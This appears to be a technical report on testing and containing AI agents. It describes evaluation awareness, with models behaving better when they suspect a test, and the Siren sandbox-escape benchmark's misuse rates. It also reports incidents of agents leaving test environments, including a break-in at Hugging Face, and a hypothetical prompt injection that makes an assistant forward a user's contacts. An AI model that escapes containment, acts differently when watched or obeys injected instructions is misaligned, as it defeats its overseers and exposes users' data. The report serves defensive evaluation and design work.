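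Synthetic chats are often too neat. Everyone answers the question, the sums add up, and the secret appears in a single clear sentence. Testers can measure how realistic the chats are by showing people a mixture of synthetic chats and real ones that volunteers have agreed to share. If people can tell them apart, the synthetic chats need more work.

The sandbox itself can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in one of its sandboxes, blocked outside network access except to language models, and asked the agent to find out where it was. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred the operator's full name, worked out part of the cloud infrastructure and reconstructed a timeline of research activity. Some of the clues were personal data about the staff. The test involved only one agent, which was explicitly told to look, so it doesn't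 show how often a model would notice such clues during ordinary work.

Evaluation awareness means that a model detects that it is in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised many of Anthropic's test environments in 2025 and generally behaved unusually well afterwards, the company acknowledged in a document quoted in Tangermann's *Anthropic Safety Researchers Run Into Trouble*. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught.

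The most detailed recent figures come from Siren, a test of how models behave in a deliberately flawed sandbox. Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Bets On AI Agents* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was adding Siren to its pre-release checks. The test has more than 1,700 scenarios, and Anthropic counts a case as misuse if the model uses something outside the sandbox in a way that no reasonable reading of its task permits. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, the four newest models did this in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios, compared with 12.7% and 25.8% for two older ones. But the newest models also said more often that they suspected a test, in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the older two.

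The newer models might therefore be better behaved or just better at spotting tests. The published figures allow a rough check. Claude Sonnet 5.5 voiced suspicion in 67% of scenarios, so it voiced none in 33%. Its misuse rate was at most 1.6%. Even if all of that misuse happened in the scenarios without voiced suspicion, the rate there would be

1.6% / 0.33 ≈ 4.8%

This is still well below 12.7%, so voiced suspicion alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. The check is weak, though, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down, and the scenarios that raised no suspicion may also have offered less temptation. According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot tell whether suspecting a test makes the models stay inside the sandbox or whether training produced both tendencies.

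Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse. *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026) reports that Oscar O'Rahilly, one of Siren's designers, said Claude may have respected limits better in other experiments when it took the situation to be real. A model might behave this way if it treats an obvious test as a game in which nobody can get hurt. This fits Anthropic's account of the 2026 evaluation incidents, in which its latest model stopped an attack once it recognised that it was on the open internet, although an older one sometimes carried on. A reviewer therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a few points to the failure rate, because the direction of the error is unknown.

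Siren's percentages are more useful for comparing models under the same conditions. They are not estimates for ordinary use, because Anthropic chose flaws that were easy to find, made some tasks impossible to finish inside the sandbox and ran the models without the safeguards in its products. The provider of Ana's assistant could compare versions in a similar way, using both plain and realistic chats. A large gap between the two would be a sign that the test is influencing the result.

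### Testing the sandbox itself

A sandbox needs an acceptance test before anyone puts a model in it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three of that year's incidents to a configuration error in another company's test environment, which gave models internet access they were not supposed to have. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but nobody had verified this.

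TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, recommends a scoring scheme from March 2026 that divides a sandbox into seven layers. The scheme's community is still reviewing it, and Coder sells products in this field, but the layers make a practical checklist. The checks below apply them to the sandbox for Ana's assistant.

| Layer | Check before the first run |
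|---|---|
| Isolation of the computation | Record the type of boundary and confirm that all security updates are in place |
| Resource limits | Start a program that uses too much memory and time, and confirm that the sandbox stops it |
| Files | Try to read and change a marked file outside the permitted folder |
| Network | Try to contact a server that the testers control, and confirm that nothing arrives |
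| Credentials | Search the saved image for working passwords and keys; replace them with dummies that trigger an alarm |
| Actions | Attempt something forbidden, such as deleting a log |
| Records | Perform a known list of actions and confirm that every one appears in the logs |

The scheme also scores how firmly a sandbox enforces each limit, from 0 to 4. A limit scores 0 if nothing enforces it and 1 if the program inside the sandbox can ignore it. It scores 2 if software enforces it but an operator could change it, and 3 if the kernel enforces it and nobody can undo it during the run. It scores 4 if it is part of the system's structure. A statement in the model's instructions that it has no internet access would score 0 or 1, however strongly worded.

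Someone who did not build the sandbox should carry out the network check, and a separate device on the connection should confirm the result, because software inside the sandbox could wrongly report that traffic is blocked. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can't override* recommends testing what happens when a task fails, a tool breaks or hostile text redirects the agent, and confirming that the system stops the violation. The test of Ana's assistant already creates all three conditions, so the testers can rehearse them with a simple script before they use the model.

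Dummy credentials are safer than real ones with limited rights. A real key for a test account may still grant access that everyone has forgotten about, and a model can find the key just by reading a file. If a task needs a working key, a proxy outside the sandbox can insert it into approved requests. Willison's tools do this, so the agent's code handles only a placeholder.

Each sandbox also needs a named owner who approves the first run, receives the alarms and may stop the test without asking anyone. A named owner is especially important when a provider hires another company to run its tests, because each may assume the other has checked the network. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside testers must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

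The owner needs a fast stop procedure. If an agent takes one action every two seconds and the person on duty responds after 20 minutes, the agent can take 600 actions in the meantime. An unexpected outgoing connection should therefore stop the run automatically. With a design like Inspect's, cutting off the model prevents new commands but doesn't end programs already running in the sandbox, so the procedure must also freeze the sandbox, disconnect its network and keep the logs for investigators. The team should practise the procedure, and should repeat the acceptance test after every change to the sandbox.

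### Whether a good sandbox is enough

Specialists disagree about how effective good sandboxing can be. The disagreement intensified in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

Many security practitioners blame poor preparation. McKerchar, head of security at Sophos, argues that security principles from the past three decades still determine the outcome. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, thinks that even an open model from 2025 could have done something similar with the right software around it. He thinks the event would surprise only people who assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. If they are right, companies mainly need to apply protections that already exist.

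Sabin (2026) reports in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that other researchers doubt that better security controls alone will prevent a repeat. One reason is that sandboxes are software and have flaws. According to Infobae, Darya Kaviani, who helped design Siren, expects models to keep improving at finding unknown flaws, so much will depend on whether models that find flaws go on to exploit them. Another reason is that the connections agents need for their work can also carry harmful instructions. Green, quoted by Willison, argues that agents in separate sandboxes can still pass such instructions to each other if they share email, documents or chats.

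CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, says that a sandbox controls which services an agent can reach but not what it may do there. In its example, an agent for a gym was limited in which service it could contact but could change anyone's reservation.

AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* agrees that known methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but denies that controlling agents is a solved problem. It favours investing more in restrictions outside the model, which it expects to reduce incidents more effectively than further work on the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the damage a failure could do keeps growing as agents get more access, which is a reason to use both approaches.

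The practitioners have the stronger case for tests that need no outside connection. Testers can run the synthetic chat, the mock cloud and the test model on dedicated machines with no route to the internet, so a model that finds a flaw in one layer gains little. The practitioners' case is weaker for tests on live websites or with real accounts, because the agent needs connections that it could use to do harm. Their case is weakest for the released product. Ana's assistant could stay inside its sandbox and still send her landlord a threatening note through a messaging app it needs for its job.

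## Restricting what a deployed model can reach

Suppose a new member of the flat's group chat posts a message telling the assistant to forward Ana's contact list to his number. Ana then asks the assistant to work out who owes what for the repairs and write a note to the landlord. The model reads the chat, treats the message as an instruction and tries to forward the contact list.

Training can make such manipulation rarer, but Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, think it infeasible for the foreseeable future to make language models resist all of it. They argue that an agent should stay secure even when an attacker controls what its model writes, which is the aim of capability isolation.

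### Least privilege and unforgeable rights

The idea is older than language models. In *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described a computer that keeps a list of capabilities for each running computation. Each entry points to one object, such as a file, and specifies what the computation may do with it. The operating system maintains the list, and the program can refer only to entries already in it. A program that guesses the name of a secret file still cannot open it, because it cannot forge an entry.

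Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), under which every program should have only the rights its job requires. They also wanted systems to check every access, refuse by default, and be easy enough to use that people apply the protection correctly.

On Ana's phone, the component that summarises messages might have one capability, to read the flat chat. It has no entry for the contact list, so the newcomer's message fails however persuasive it is. In general, if *P* is the set of rules and A(*P*) the set of actions they allow, then

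actions the assistant carries out ⊆ A(P)

A check on the model's actions works regardless of what the model has read, provided that every action passes through the check, the model cannot change the rules, and the check interprets each action in the same way as the program that carries it out. An instruction to the model such as "never share contacts" meets none of these conditions. Pirch and colleagues point out that many agents keep their security guidance in text files that the model reads along with everything else, so later text can override it.

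### A checkpoint for every action

Microsoft's pattern for edge AI puts a mediator between the model and its tools. The mediator is ordinary software with fixed rules, and it treats the model's output as a recommendation. It checks the action, the arguments and the frequency, and releases credentials only for an action it has approved. For Ana's request, the rules might be:

| Check | Rule |
|---|---|
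| Action | Read a chat, look up a contact, save a draft, send a message |
| Arguments | Only the flat chat; only the landlord's contact; messages only to the landlord |
| Frequency | One message per request |
| Credentials | Use the messaging key only for a message that has passed the other checks |

The newcomer's instruction fails because the assistant can look up only the landlord, not the full contact list, and can't send anything to the newcomer's number.

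In a split system, the mediator for Ana's messages belongs on the phone, where the messaging app runs. There it can apply the same rules to both models and keep working when she loses her connection. Tools that run on the server, such as a web search, need a mediator there too, and a reviewer should confirm that the two sets of rules agree.

A mediator on the phone protects Ana from a misled model, but it doesn't protect the provider from a device owner who alters the mediator. Microsoft's pattern therefore includes attestation of the mediator.

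### Separate environments for separate apps

*IsolateGPT* (2024) gives each application its own environment, much as a phone keeps its apps apart. According to *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), IsolateGPT asks the user to confirm potentially dangerous steps, such as communication between applications or irreversible actions.

If Ana's assistant worked this way, the model that reads the flat chat would run in a separate environment from the one that handles contacts. The injected instruction would have to cross between them, and the phone would prompt Ana for permission first. This stops the attack only if she says no. "Allow Chat to use Contacts?" sounds harmless, but "Send all 214 contacts to a number you have never written to?" would probably make her hesitate.

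All four open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues examined put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context, so the output of one tool could influence how the agent used the next.

### Rules written for each task

Fixed rules that suit every request have to be broad. Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, uses a language model to write a new set of rules for each task. The model sees only the user's request and the list of tools at this stage, so no outsider's text can influence it. For the repair question it might write:

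- Allow reading a chat if the chat is the flat chat.
- Allow looking up a contact if the name is the landlord's.
- Allow saving a draft if the recipient is the landlord.

Ordinary software then checks every tool call against these rules and blocks anything that matches none of them.

Some tasks need more rights as they go on. The chat might mention that the plumber's invoice is in an email, for example. Progent's model can then propose new rules, but by now it has read the chat, and the newcomer's message may have fooled it. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, therefore compares the old rules *P* with the proposed rules *P*′. It tests whether

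A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Progent applies new rules automatically if they allow nothing that the old ones blocked. Any other change needs approval. For example, a proposal to let the assistant read all contacts and message anyone would need approval, because the old rules blocked both.

The solver can detect a request for wider permissions but can't determine whether it is justified. Permission to read the invoice and permission to read the contact list both count as widening, so a person or a further rule has to distinguish between them.

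### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, prevents the injected message from influencing the plan at all. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) and *CaMeLoT* (2026), two papers that build on it, CaMeL divides the work as follows:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: read the flat chat, extract who has paid, calculate the shares, draft a note to the landlord.
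2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and extracts the values that the program asks for.
3. An interpreter runs the program, stores the values and calls the tools.

The program has no step that forwards contacts, and the quarantined model cannot add one. The newcomer can still change a value, for example by claiming that Ben has paid.

A false value can be dangerous if it determines where something goes. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to send the note to the landlord's new number, which is somewhere in the chat, and the newcomer has posted his own number as the landlord's. The plan is correct, but it would send the note to the newcomer. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses an altered recipient to illustrate the purpose of CaMeL's second protection. CaMeL tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it, and checks these tags against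 a policy before each tool call. (CaMeL calls the tags "capabilities", although they describe data rather than a program's rights.) A policy could block sending anything to a number that came from a chat message.

### Following each value to its destination

FIDES, described by Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, also tracks where data came from, but its planner can choose each step after seeing earlier results. Every piece of data has a label with its possible readers and writers. When the system combines two pieces, *x* and *y*, it combines the labels:

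readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(x, y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

Only people who could read both pieces may read the result, and anyone who could write either piece may have influenced it.

FIDES then applies two kinds of policy. A confidentiality policy allows a message only if every recipient may read its contents. Only Ana may read her contact list, so the newcomer can't receive it or anything derived from it. An integrity policy allows an important action only if trusted data led to the decision to take it. The newcomer's message is untrusted, so a decision based on it can't trigger a message to anyone.

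These policies would be of little use if reading one untrusted message blocked every later action. FIDES therefore replaces the untrusted text the planner would see with a variable that stands for it. The planner can pass this variable to a quarantined model for a summary, then put the summary in a draft, without reading the text or the summary.

Sometimes the planner needs a fact about the hidden text, such as whether any bill is unpaid. The quarantined model can return yes or no, which gives an attacker at most one bit of influence, too little to carry an instruction. But twenty such answers can carry twenty bits, or about a million combinations, so a policy should limit how many the planner may use. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need it.

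Confidentiality labels can block a message that the user wants to send. Only members of the flat chat may read it, and the landlord is not a member, so a strict policy would block the note Ana asked for. The provider could drop the confidentiality check when Ana herself has requested the message, but then the note might mention that Ben has lost his job. Ana has to check the text, because the labels can't show which details she meant to share.

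### Attacks stopped and tasks left unfinished

Costa et al. and Shi et al. both used AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. An agent carries out ordinary tasks while emails, files or web pages contain hidden instructions meant to make it do something else.

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against a basic agent using GPT-4o. FIDES without policy checks still allowed 21, but with the checks on, none succeeded. A basic agent with the same kind of labels and checks also stopped them all, so the benefit of FIDES lies in how many tasks it can still finish. These are the percentages of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

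| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than the basic agent when both ran with checks. Averaged over the four environments, the basic agent without checks finished 84% of tasks and FIDES with checks finished 50%, which is a large drop for a product. Some of the refusals were intended, because many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity policy forbids. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names. With o1, a stronger model at the time, completion of travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%, so the drop would probably be smaller with current models.

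The figure of zero successful attacks also depends on what counts as a success. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with checks. Costa and colleagues removed such cases after reading them, because the policies had blocked the action, the policies permitted it, or the attack had changed only text. This fairly tests whether the policies work as written, but it doesn't show that users would be happy with every result the policies permit.

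Shi and colleagues tested Progent with several ways of handling requests for wider rights:

| Arrangement | Successful attacks on AgentDojo |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First set of rules, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every widening approved | 1.0% |
| Careful person reviews the rules and every widening | 0% |

Most of the protection came from the first set of rules, which the model wrote before it saw any untrusted text. Progent kept task completion at about the level of the undefended agent. On another benchmark, ASB, it cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. Rules written by hand also stopped these attacks.

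Shi and colleagues also tried attacks designed for Progent, including messages that told the rule-writing model to loosen the rules. These raised the success rate only slightly, even though the test setup approved every rule change. Progent also helped a more resistant agent model, Claude Sonnet 4, reducing the attack success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

The evidence for CaMeL supports the same conclusion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that it stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the resulting drop in completed tasks as comparatively modest. Shi and colleagues object that developers have to change an agent's internal design to use CaMeL but can insert Progent between an existing agent and its tools.

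All of these systems can add work for the phone. Progent calls a model to write and update rules, and FIDES and CaMeL may call a second model to read messages. The papers mainly measure unfinished tasks and approvals. As with guard models, the provider of Ana's assistant would have to measure the delay and battery use itself. It would also have to test these systems with its own small model, which might handle plans and variables less well than GPT-4o did.

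### What the proofs assume

Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. Roughly, if two sets of data differ only in their secrets, the same sequence of steps has the same visible effects on both. The proof treats the model as deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. The labels must also be right, because FIDES will let the assistant publish the contact list if the app marks it as public.

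Explicit secrecy does not cover what an observer can infer from which actions the assistant takes. Suppose the assistant sends Ben a payment reminder only if the chat shows that he has a job. The reminder contains no secret, but anyone who knows the rule can learn about his employment from whether it arrives. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger property that would prevent this, but it would forbid nearly all visible actions once the assistant had read anything private. The proof also does not cover timing or packet sizes, so FIDES would not stop the traffic attacks described earlier.

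Progent's guarantee concerns rights instead of secrets. Between approvals, the set of permitted actions can only shrink:

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

If *P*₀ already allows messages to everyone, this guarantee offers little protection. Shi and colleagues assume that the user's own request is harmless and that Progent intercepts every tool call. The second assumption can fail when Progent runs as a proxy, a go-between that needs no changes to the agent. It then doesn't intercept calls to the agent's built-in tools that don't use the proxy's connection.

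### Agents on the user's own computer

Pirch and colleagues tested how well existing agents enforce such limits on a machine the user controls. They chose OpenClaw and three similar agents: IronClaw, which its developers designed for security; Nanobot, which has a deliberately small core; and NemoClaw, Nvidia's wrapper that runs OpenClaw inside a container. Each attack started from the same saved virtual machine, and software in the operating system's kernel recorded what the agent did. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

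| Agent | Attacks that worked | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | 7 | 8 | 1 |

The totals count a trivial leak the same as a takeover, so they are a poor way to rank the agents, and the pattern of failures is more informative. NemoClaw's container blocked four of the five attacks on the host's files, settings and credentials, but all five attacks across users, tools and memory succeeded inside it. All four agents let one user obtain another's data and sent messages to people they had no permission to contact. Most of the attacks on IronClaw still worked when the researchers replaced its model with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 2.5, which suggests the faults lie mainly in the software around the model.

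Coding agents are a more common case, and many run with all the permissions of the person who started them. Prasakis built SideKernel to make isolation easier on a Mac. A single command starts a microVM and gives the agent access to the current folder. Another file can enter only after the user approves it outside the sandbox. A proxy on the Mac adds login details to the agent's requests, so they stay out of the sandbox after the first login.

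Prasakis accepted some risks for convenience. The agent can read, change or destroy anything in the shared folder. A switch can block all outside traffic except to the service that runs the model, but the user can't allow just one more website. If the agent needs a single online manual, the user has to give it access to the whole internet.

Prasakis compared the usability of five working products by checking for 23 features, such as pasting an image or keeping installed software after a restart. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19, and the other three had 12. The developer of one product chose and scored the tests, which checked whether a feature existed, not how easy it was to use. Two of the four features SideKernel lacks concern security, because it neither lists the sites an agent contacts nor limits access to approved ones. Prasakis reports no speed measurements or formal security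 review. Four of the 33 people in his survey who had used a sandbox complained that it was slow.

Of the 68 coding-agent users in that survey, 35 had never used a sandbox and seven had stopped using one. Twenty-one of the 35 had never considered it, 11 knew of no good option and nine thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort. Seven people answered that the isolation built into their coding agent was enough, so the survey may undercount people with some protection. But a third of the users worked in security, and Prasakis expects sandboxes to be rarer among the general public.

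Cloud-hosted agents avoid this problem because the host can isolate every user's agent by default. Prasakis notes that the major commercial platforms, such as E2B and Vercel Sandbox, also use microVMs. A hosted agent can reach only the files that the user uploads, but the host then holds those files. If the user connects an email account, a hosted agent can misuse it as easily as a local agent can.

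### When people approve everything

People who see too many approval requests start to approve them without reading. Attackers can exploit this by making the assistant ask repeatedly. Pirch and colleagues expect users to grant agents overly broad permissions, as they often do on mobile phones.

The best remedy is to ask the user for approval less often. On the AgentDojo benchmark, only 6% of Progent's rule changes expanded the assistant's permissions and needed approval. At that rate, if Ana's assistant changed its rules 50 times a day, she would get about three approval requests. Real tasks may require approval more often.

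When Progent approved everything in a test, attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time, compared with none when a careful person decided. This gives a rough idea of what happens when nobody reads the questions. Approval was a small part of the protection in that test. A provider should run the same test on its own product. If the success rate jumps when a script approves everything, the design depends too much on Ana reading each question carefully.

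### When the rules are too broad

A rule that lets an assistant "use messages" allows it to send a note to the user's landlord, but also to send the user's contact list to an attacker. Providers have a reason to write such broad rules, because blocking an action annoys the user immediately, while an unnecessary permission may cause no trouble for months. IronClaw, for instance, has only four permissions for its sandboxed tools.

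Limiting the arguments a model can pass to a tool helps more than limiting which tools it can use. Shi and colleagues compared Progent, which limits arguments, with a defence that removes whole tools before a task begins. Removing whole tools let more attacks through and left more tasks unfinished, because the defence could only allow every use of a tool or block it entirely.

A reviewer can look for excessive permissions by comparing what the rules allow with what the assistant has actually done. If the rules let the assistant message any of Ana's 214 contacts but it has written to only three people in a month, a narrower rule would probably cause her little inconvenience. Before enforcing the narrower rule, the provider can test it in the background and record what it would have blocked.

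### When the permitted action is the harmful one

If Ana has asked the assistant to send the landlord the total, no permission check will stop it from sending him a false one. Shi and colleagues exclude this kind of attack from Progent's scope, giving the example of an attacker who persuades an agent to prefer one product among several valid choices. Costa and colleagues give a similar case, in which a malicious email makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary.

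The rules can still limit the damage. If each request allows only one message to one permitted recipient, a misled model can send Ana's landlord an embarrassing message but can't send it to everyone she knows. For actions with serious or permanent consequences, Microsoft calls for independent approval, an interlock that physically or logically prevents the action, or a design that fails safely. For example, a payment could wait an hour before leaving the account so that Ana has time to cancel it.

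Approval helps only if Ana can check what she is approving. If the assistant shows her a polished note but hides the calculation, she may approve a false total. The phone could show the messages behind each amount and who wrote them, and the labels in CaMeL or FIDES would make this easier. Some harm will still get through, and a provider that can't tolerate it should not let the assistant take the action at all.

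### Widening rights in stages

The same mediator can also serve as a test instrument, because it records what the model tried to do without letting the harm occur. The provider can release Ana's assistant with few rights and add more as evidence accumulates:

1. The assistant may read the chat that Ana has opened and write drafts.
2. It may also look up the contact she names.
3. It may also send a message to that contact after she approves it.
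4. It may send routine messages to that contact without approval, at most one a day.

As in a sandbox test, the sending tool has to be on the model's list from the start, even though the mediator refuses every attempt to use it.

Suppose the mediator refuses 90 actions during 3,000 requests in stage 1. With invented numbers, the reviewers might find:

| Refused action | Number | Likely response |
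|---|---|---|
| Looking up the landlord's number | 70 | The task needs this right, so grant it in stage 2 |
| Reading an unrelated chat | 16 | The model chose badly; keep the limit and improve the model |
| Sending a message because the chat told it to | 4 | Prompt injection succeeded; investigate before allowing any sending |

Four attempts in 3,000 requests is a rate of 0.13%. At a million such requests a day, a stage with no effective limit on sending would let through about 1,300 unwanted messages daily. Even with no attempts in the test, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.1% by the 3/n rule.

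It is also useful to record what the model does after a call is blocked. Progent tells the agent why it blocked the call and suggests trying other tools or arguments. This helps the agent correct honest mistakes, but a misled model can use the same information to look for another way to do what was blocked. Three different attempts to reach the newcomer's number are more worrying than one attempt followed by a normal draft.

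The log of blocked actions should leave out message text, like the app's other logs. It can usually record just the action, the type of recipient and the rule that blocked the action. In split systems, it should also record whether the local or the cloud model proposed the action, since one may be much easier to mislead than the other.

A solver like Progent's can confirm that each new stage adds only the rights the provider intended. A limit in the wider rules then also holds in any narrower version, so the provider can safely step back a stage after an incident. The limits don't depend on either model, so they still hold when the provider replaces one. The refusal rates apply only to the old model, though, so the new one should start at an earlier stage until it has its own record.

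## Observing systems in use

A mediator's log records what one version of Ana's assistant tried to do on the phones that ran it. Once the product is on sale, people use it with chats and phones that were not part of testing, so the review has to continue after release.

In the cloud, the provider runs the machines, sees every crash and can replace a model for everyone in an afternoon. It knows much less about what happens on phones. A phone may be offline for weeks, and its owner may have switched off the filter or blocked updates. Training on the device can also make the model diverge from the version that testers examined, a risk that Huang and colleagues call model drift. When a summary is bad, the chat itself would best explain why, but the provider has promised not to read it.

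### Open model servers on the internet

Outsiders can measure some edge systems without the provider's help. Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own computer, is the most studied. It normally accepts requests only from the same computer, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) notes that its programming interface has no built-in login. A stranger who finds an open server can therefore use, copy or delete its models, or add new ones.

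Scanners find such servers by contacting addresses across the internet and recording which ones respond as Ollama does. The largest published scan, *Silent Brothers* (January 2026), recorded 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Researchers at the security company SentinelLABS carried it out with Censys, a firm that maps the internet.

That total counts hosts found open over the whole scanning period, not on any one day. The scanners detected 36% of the hosts only once. A steady core of about 23,000 hosts (13%) was detected more than 100 times each and produced almost 76% of the observations. Home connections often change address, so the total may also count some computers more than once.

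Counts at a single time are much lower, and they differ from one another. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found about 10,600 public hosts in September 2025. In the same month, Cisco Talos found 1,139 with Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 in February 2026. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by the blogger insecurestack, repeated Talos's Shodan query in April 2026 and found over 25,000. The latest scan, by the security firm Rapid7 on 10 November 2026, found 7,675, according to KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026).

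| Scan | Time | Open Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos, with Shodan | September 2025 | 1,139 |
| Censys | September 2025 | About 10,600 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days, published January 2026 | 175,108 in total |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | 12,269 |
| insecurestack, with Shodan | April 2026 | Over 25,000 |
| Rapid7 | November 2026 | 7,675 |

The blogger attributes the 22-fold rise in the Shodan results mostly to real growth and partly to better indexing. The Censys count suggests that the rise came mostly from better indexing, because Censys had already found more than nine times as many servers as Shodan in the starting month. Measured from the Censys figure, the rise to 25,000 is about 2.4-fold. Repeated scans by one company are better evidence of a trend. *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reports that increase over nine months for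 AI tools in general.

Rapid7 checked the lists of models installed on these servers and found signs of outside access on 4,209 of them (54.8%). On 1,817, someone had loaded a model from a bare internet address. The true share could be higher, because outsiders who only use the models already installed leave no such sign. Some of the signs, however, may come from other researchers.

The scans also show which model formats people run at the edge. According to SentinelLABS, 72% of the formats it observed were 4-bit and 19% were 16-bit. The most common, found on 48% of hosts, was Q4_K_M, one of the compressed formats that Kaya tested. Safety results for a full-precision model therefore describe a version that few of these owners use.

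Over 48% of the hosts in the study advertised tool calling, which means the installed model supports it. The researchers take this as a sign that the systems are set up to act, but the tools usually belong to a separate program, so a scan can't show how many of these models are connected to any.

Scans also miss a great deal:

- More than a quarter of the servers that Censys found did not use Ollama's usual port, so a scan of that port alone would have missed them.
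- An open server may not have a working model. Only about 1,500 of the 10,600 hosts answered at least one of two test questions.
- A server behind a firewall doesn't answer at all, even if everyone in the company can use it.
- Phones rarely accept connections from the internet, so Ana's would never appear.
- The owner is often unknown. SentinelLABS could not determine the type of network for 16% to 19% of its records, depending on the classification.

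The search method affects which systems are found. *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a search by the security vendor Intruder that started from public logs of web certificates. It found chatbots that exposed users' conversations and more than 90 open instances of platforms for managing agents. This approach probably finds more businesses and fewer home computers, because a home server seldom has a certificate. For the hospital server in the earlier example, the provider could scan the server directly, once from the internet and once from an ordinary office computer in the building.

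### What apps reveal when researchers take them apart

Researchers can study phone apps by downloading them in bulk. For *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020, presented at a security conference in 2021), Sun, Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 Android apps from one American and two Chinese app stores. Their software unpacked each app, searched it for known machine-learning libraries and model files, and measured how random the bytes in those files were. Encrypted files can be distinguished from ordinary model files because their bytes look almost perfectly random.

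Researchers found 1,468 apps with machine learning on the device, and 602 of these (41%) stored their models without encryption. The researchers ran the apps that had encrypted models and searched the phone's memory for the decrypted versions. They report recovering models from 66% of these apps. They also report that the 18 different models they recovered affect 347 apps, or 43% of those with protection, so the two percentages are probably shares of different totals.

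In a check on 219 apps known to use machine learning, the search missed 30, or 14%. The paper reports 6.8% because it divides by all 438 apps in the check, half of which had no machine learning. The search also cannot detect models that apps download after installation, which is how apps get many of today's larger models.

*THEMIS* (2025) describes a tool that rebuilds an app's read-only model in an editable form to add a hidden mark of ownership. It worked for 81% of 403 apps from Google Play, which means many developers were still shipping models that outsiders could copy and alter.

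The newest large study, *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), covers Apple's own models instead of apps from a store. It gathered 1,137 model files from several versions of Apple's operating systems and found readable weights in 368 (32%). This does not show an improvement on the earlier 41%, because that figure counts apps, while this one counts files, including copies of the same model from different devices.

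Access to the files let the researchers test models that Apple runs silently. They ran ten of their own phishing messages through the filters that sort text messages, and the filters labelled eight or nine as "transactional", the category for routine business messages. Ten messages are too few to estimate an error rate, and the label does not show where the phone would have put the message. But the test did not require Apple's permission, and outsiders can seldom run such a test on a cloud filter.

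In *Mind your key*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the link to the cloud by running 444 iPhone apps with language-model features, intercepting the traffic and checking whether the credentials in it worked for someone else. They found exposed access to a model service in 282 apps (64%). A third of those apps sent requests through a server that required no credentials. Three months after warning the developers, the researchers judged that 72% remained exploitable. That figure is uncertain, because 72% of 282 is 203 apps, but the paper also mentions 66 remaining exploitable cases. The sample excludes apps that require payment before use, whose developers may be more careful.

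### Learning from many phones without reading any

None of these studies shows whether Ana's summaries are any good. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* gives two examples of what a provider needs to know: whether a translation model translates new slang poorly, and whether people ignore suggested replies because the replies are correct but awkward. These questions are about users as a group, and a provider can answer them without learning about any one person.

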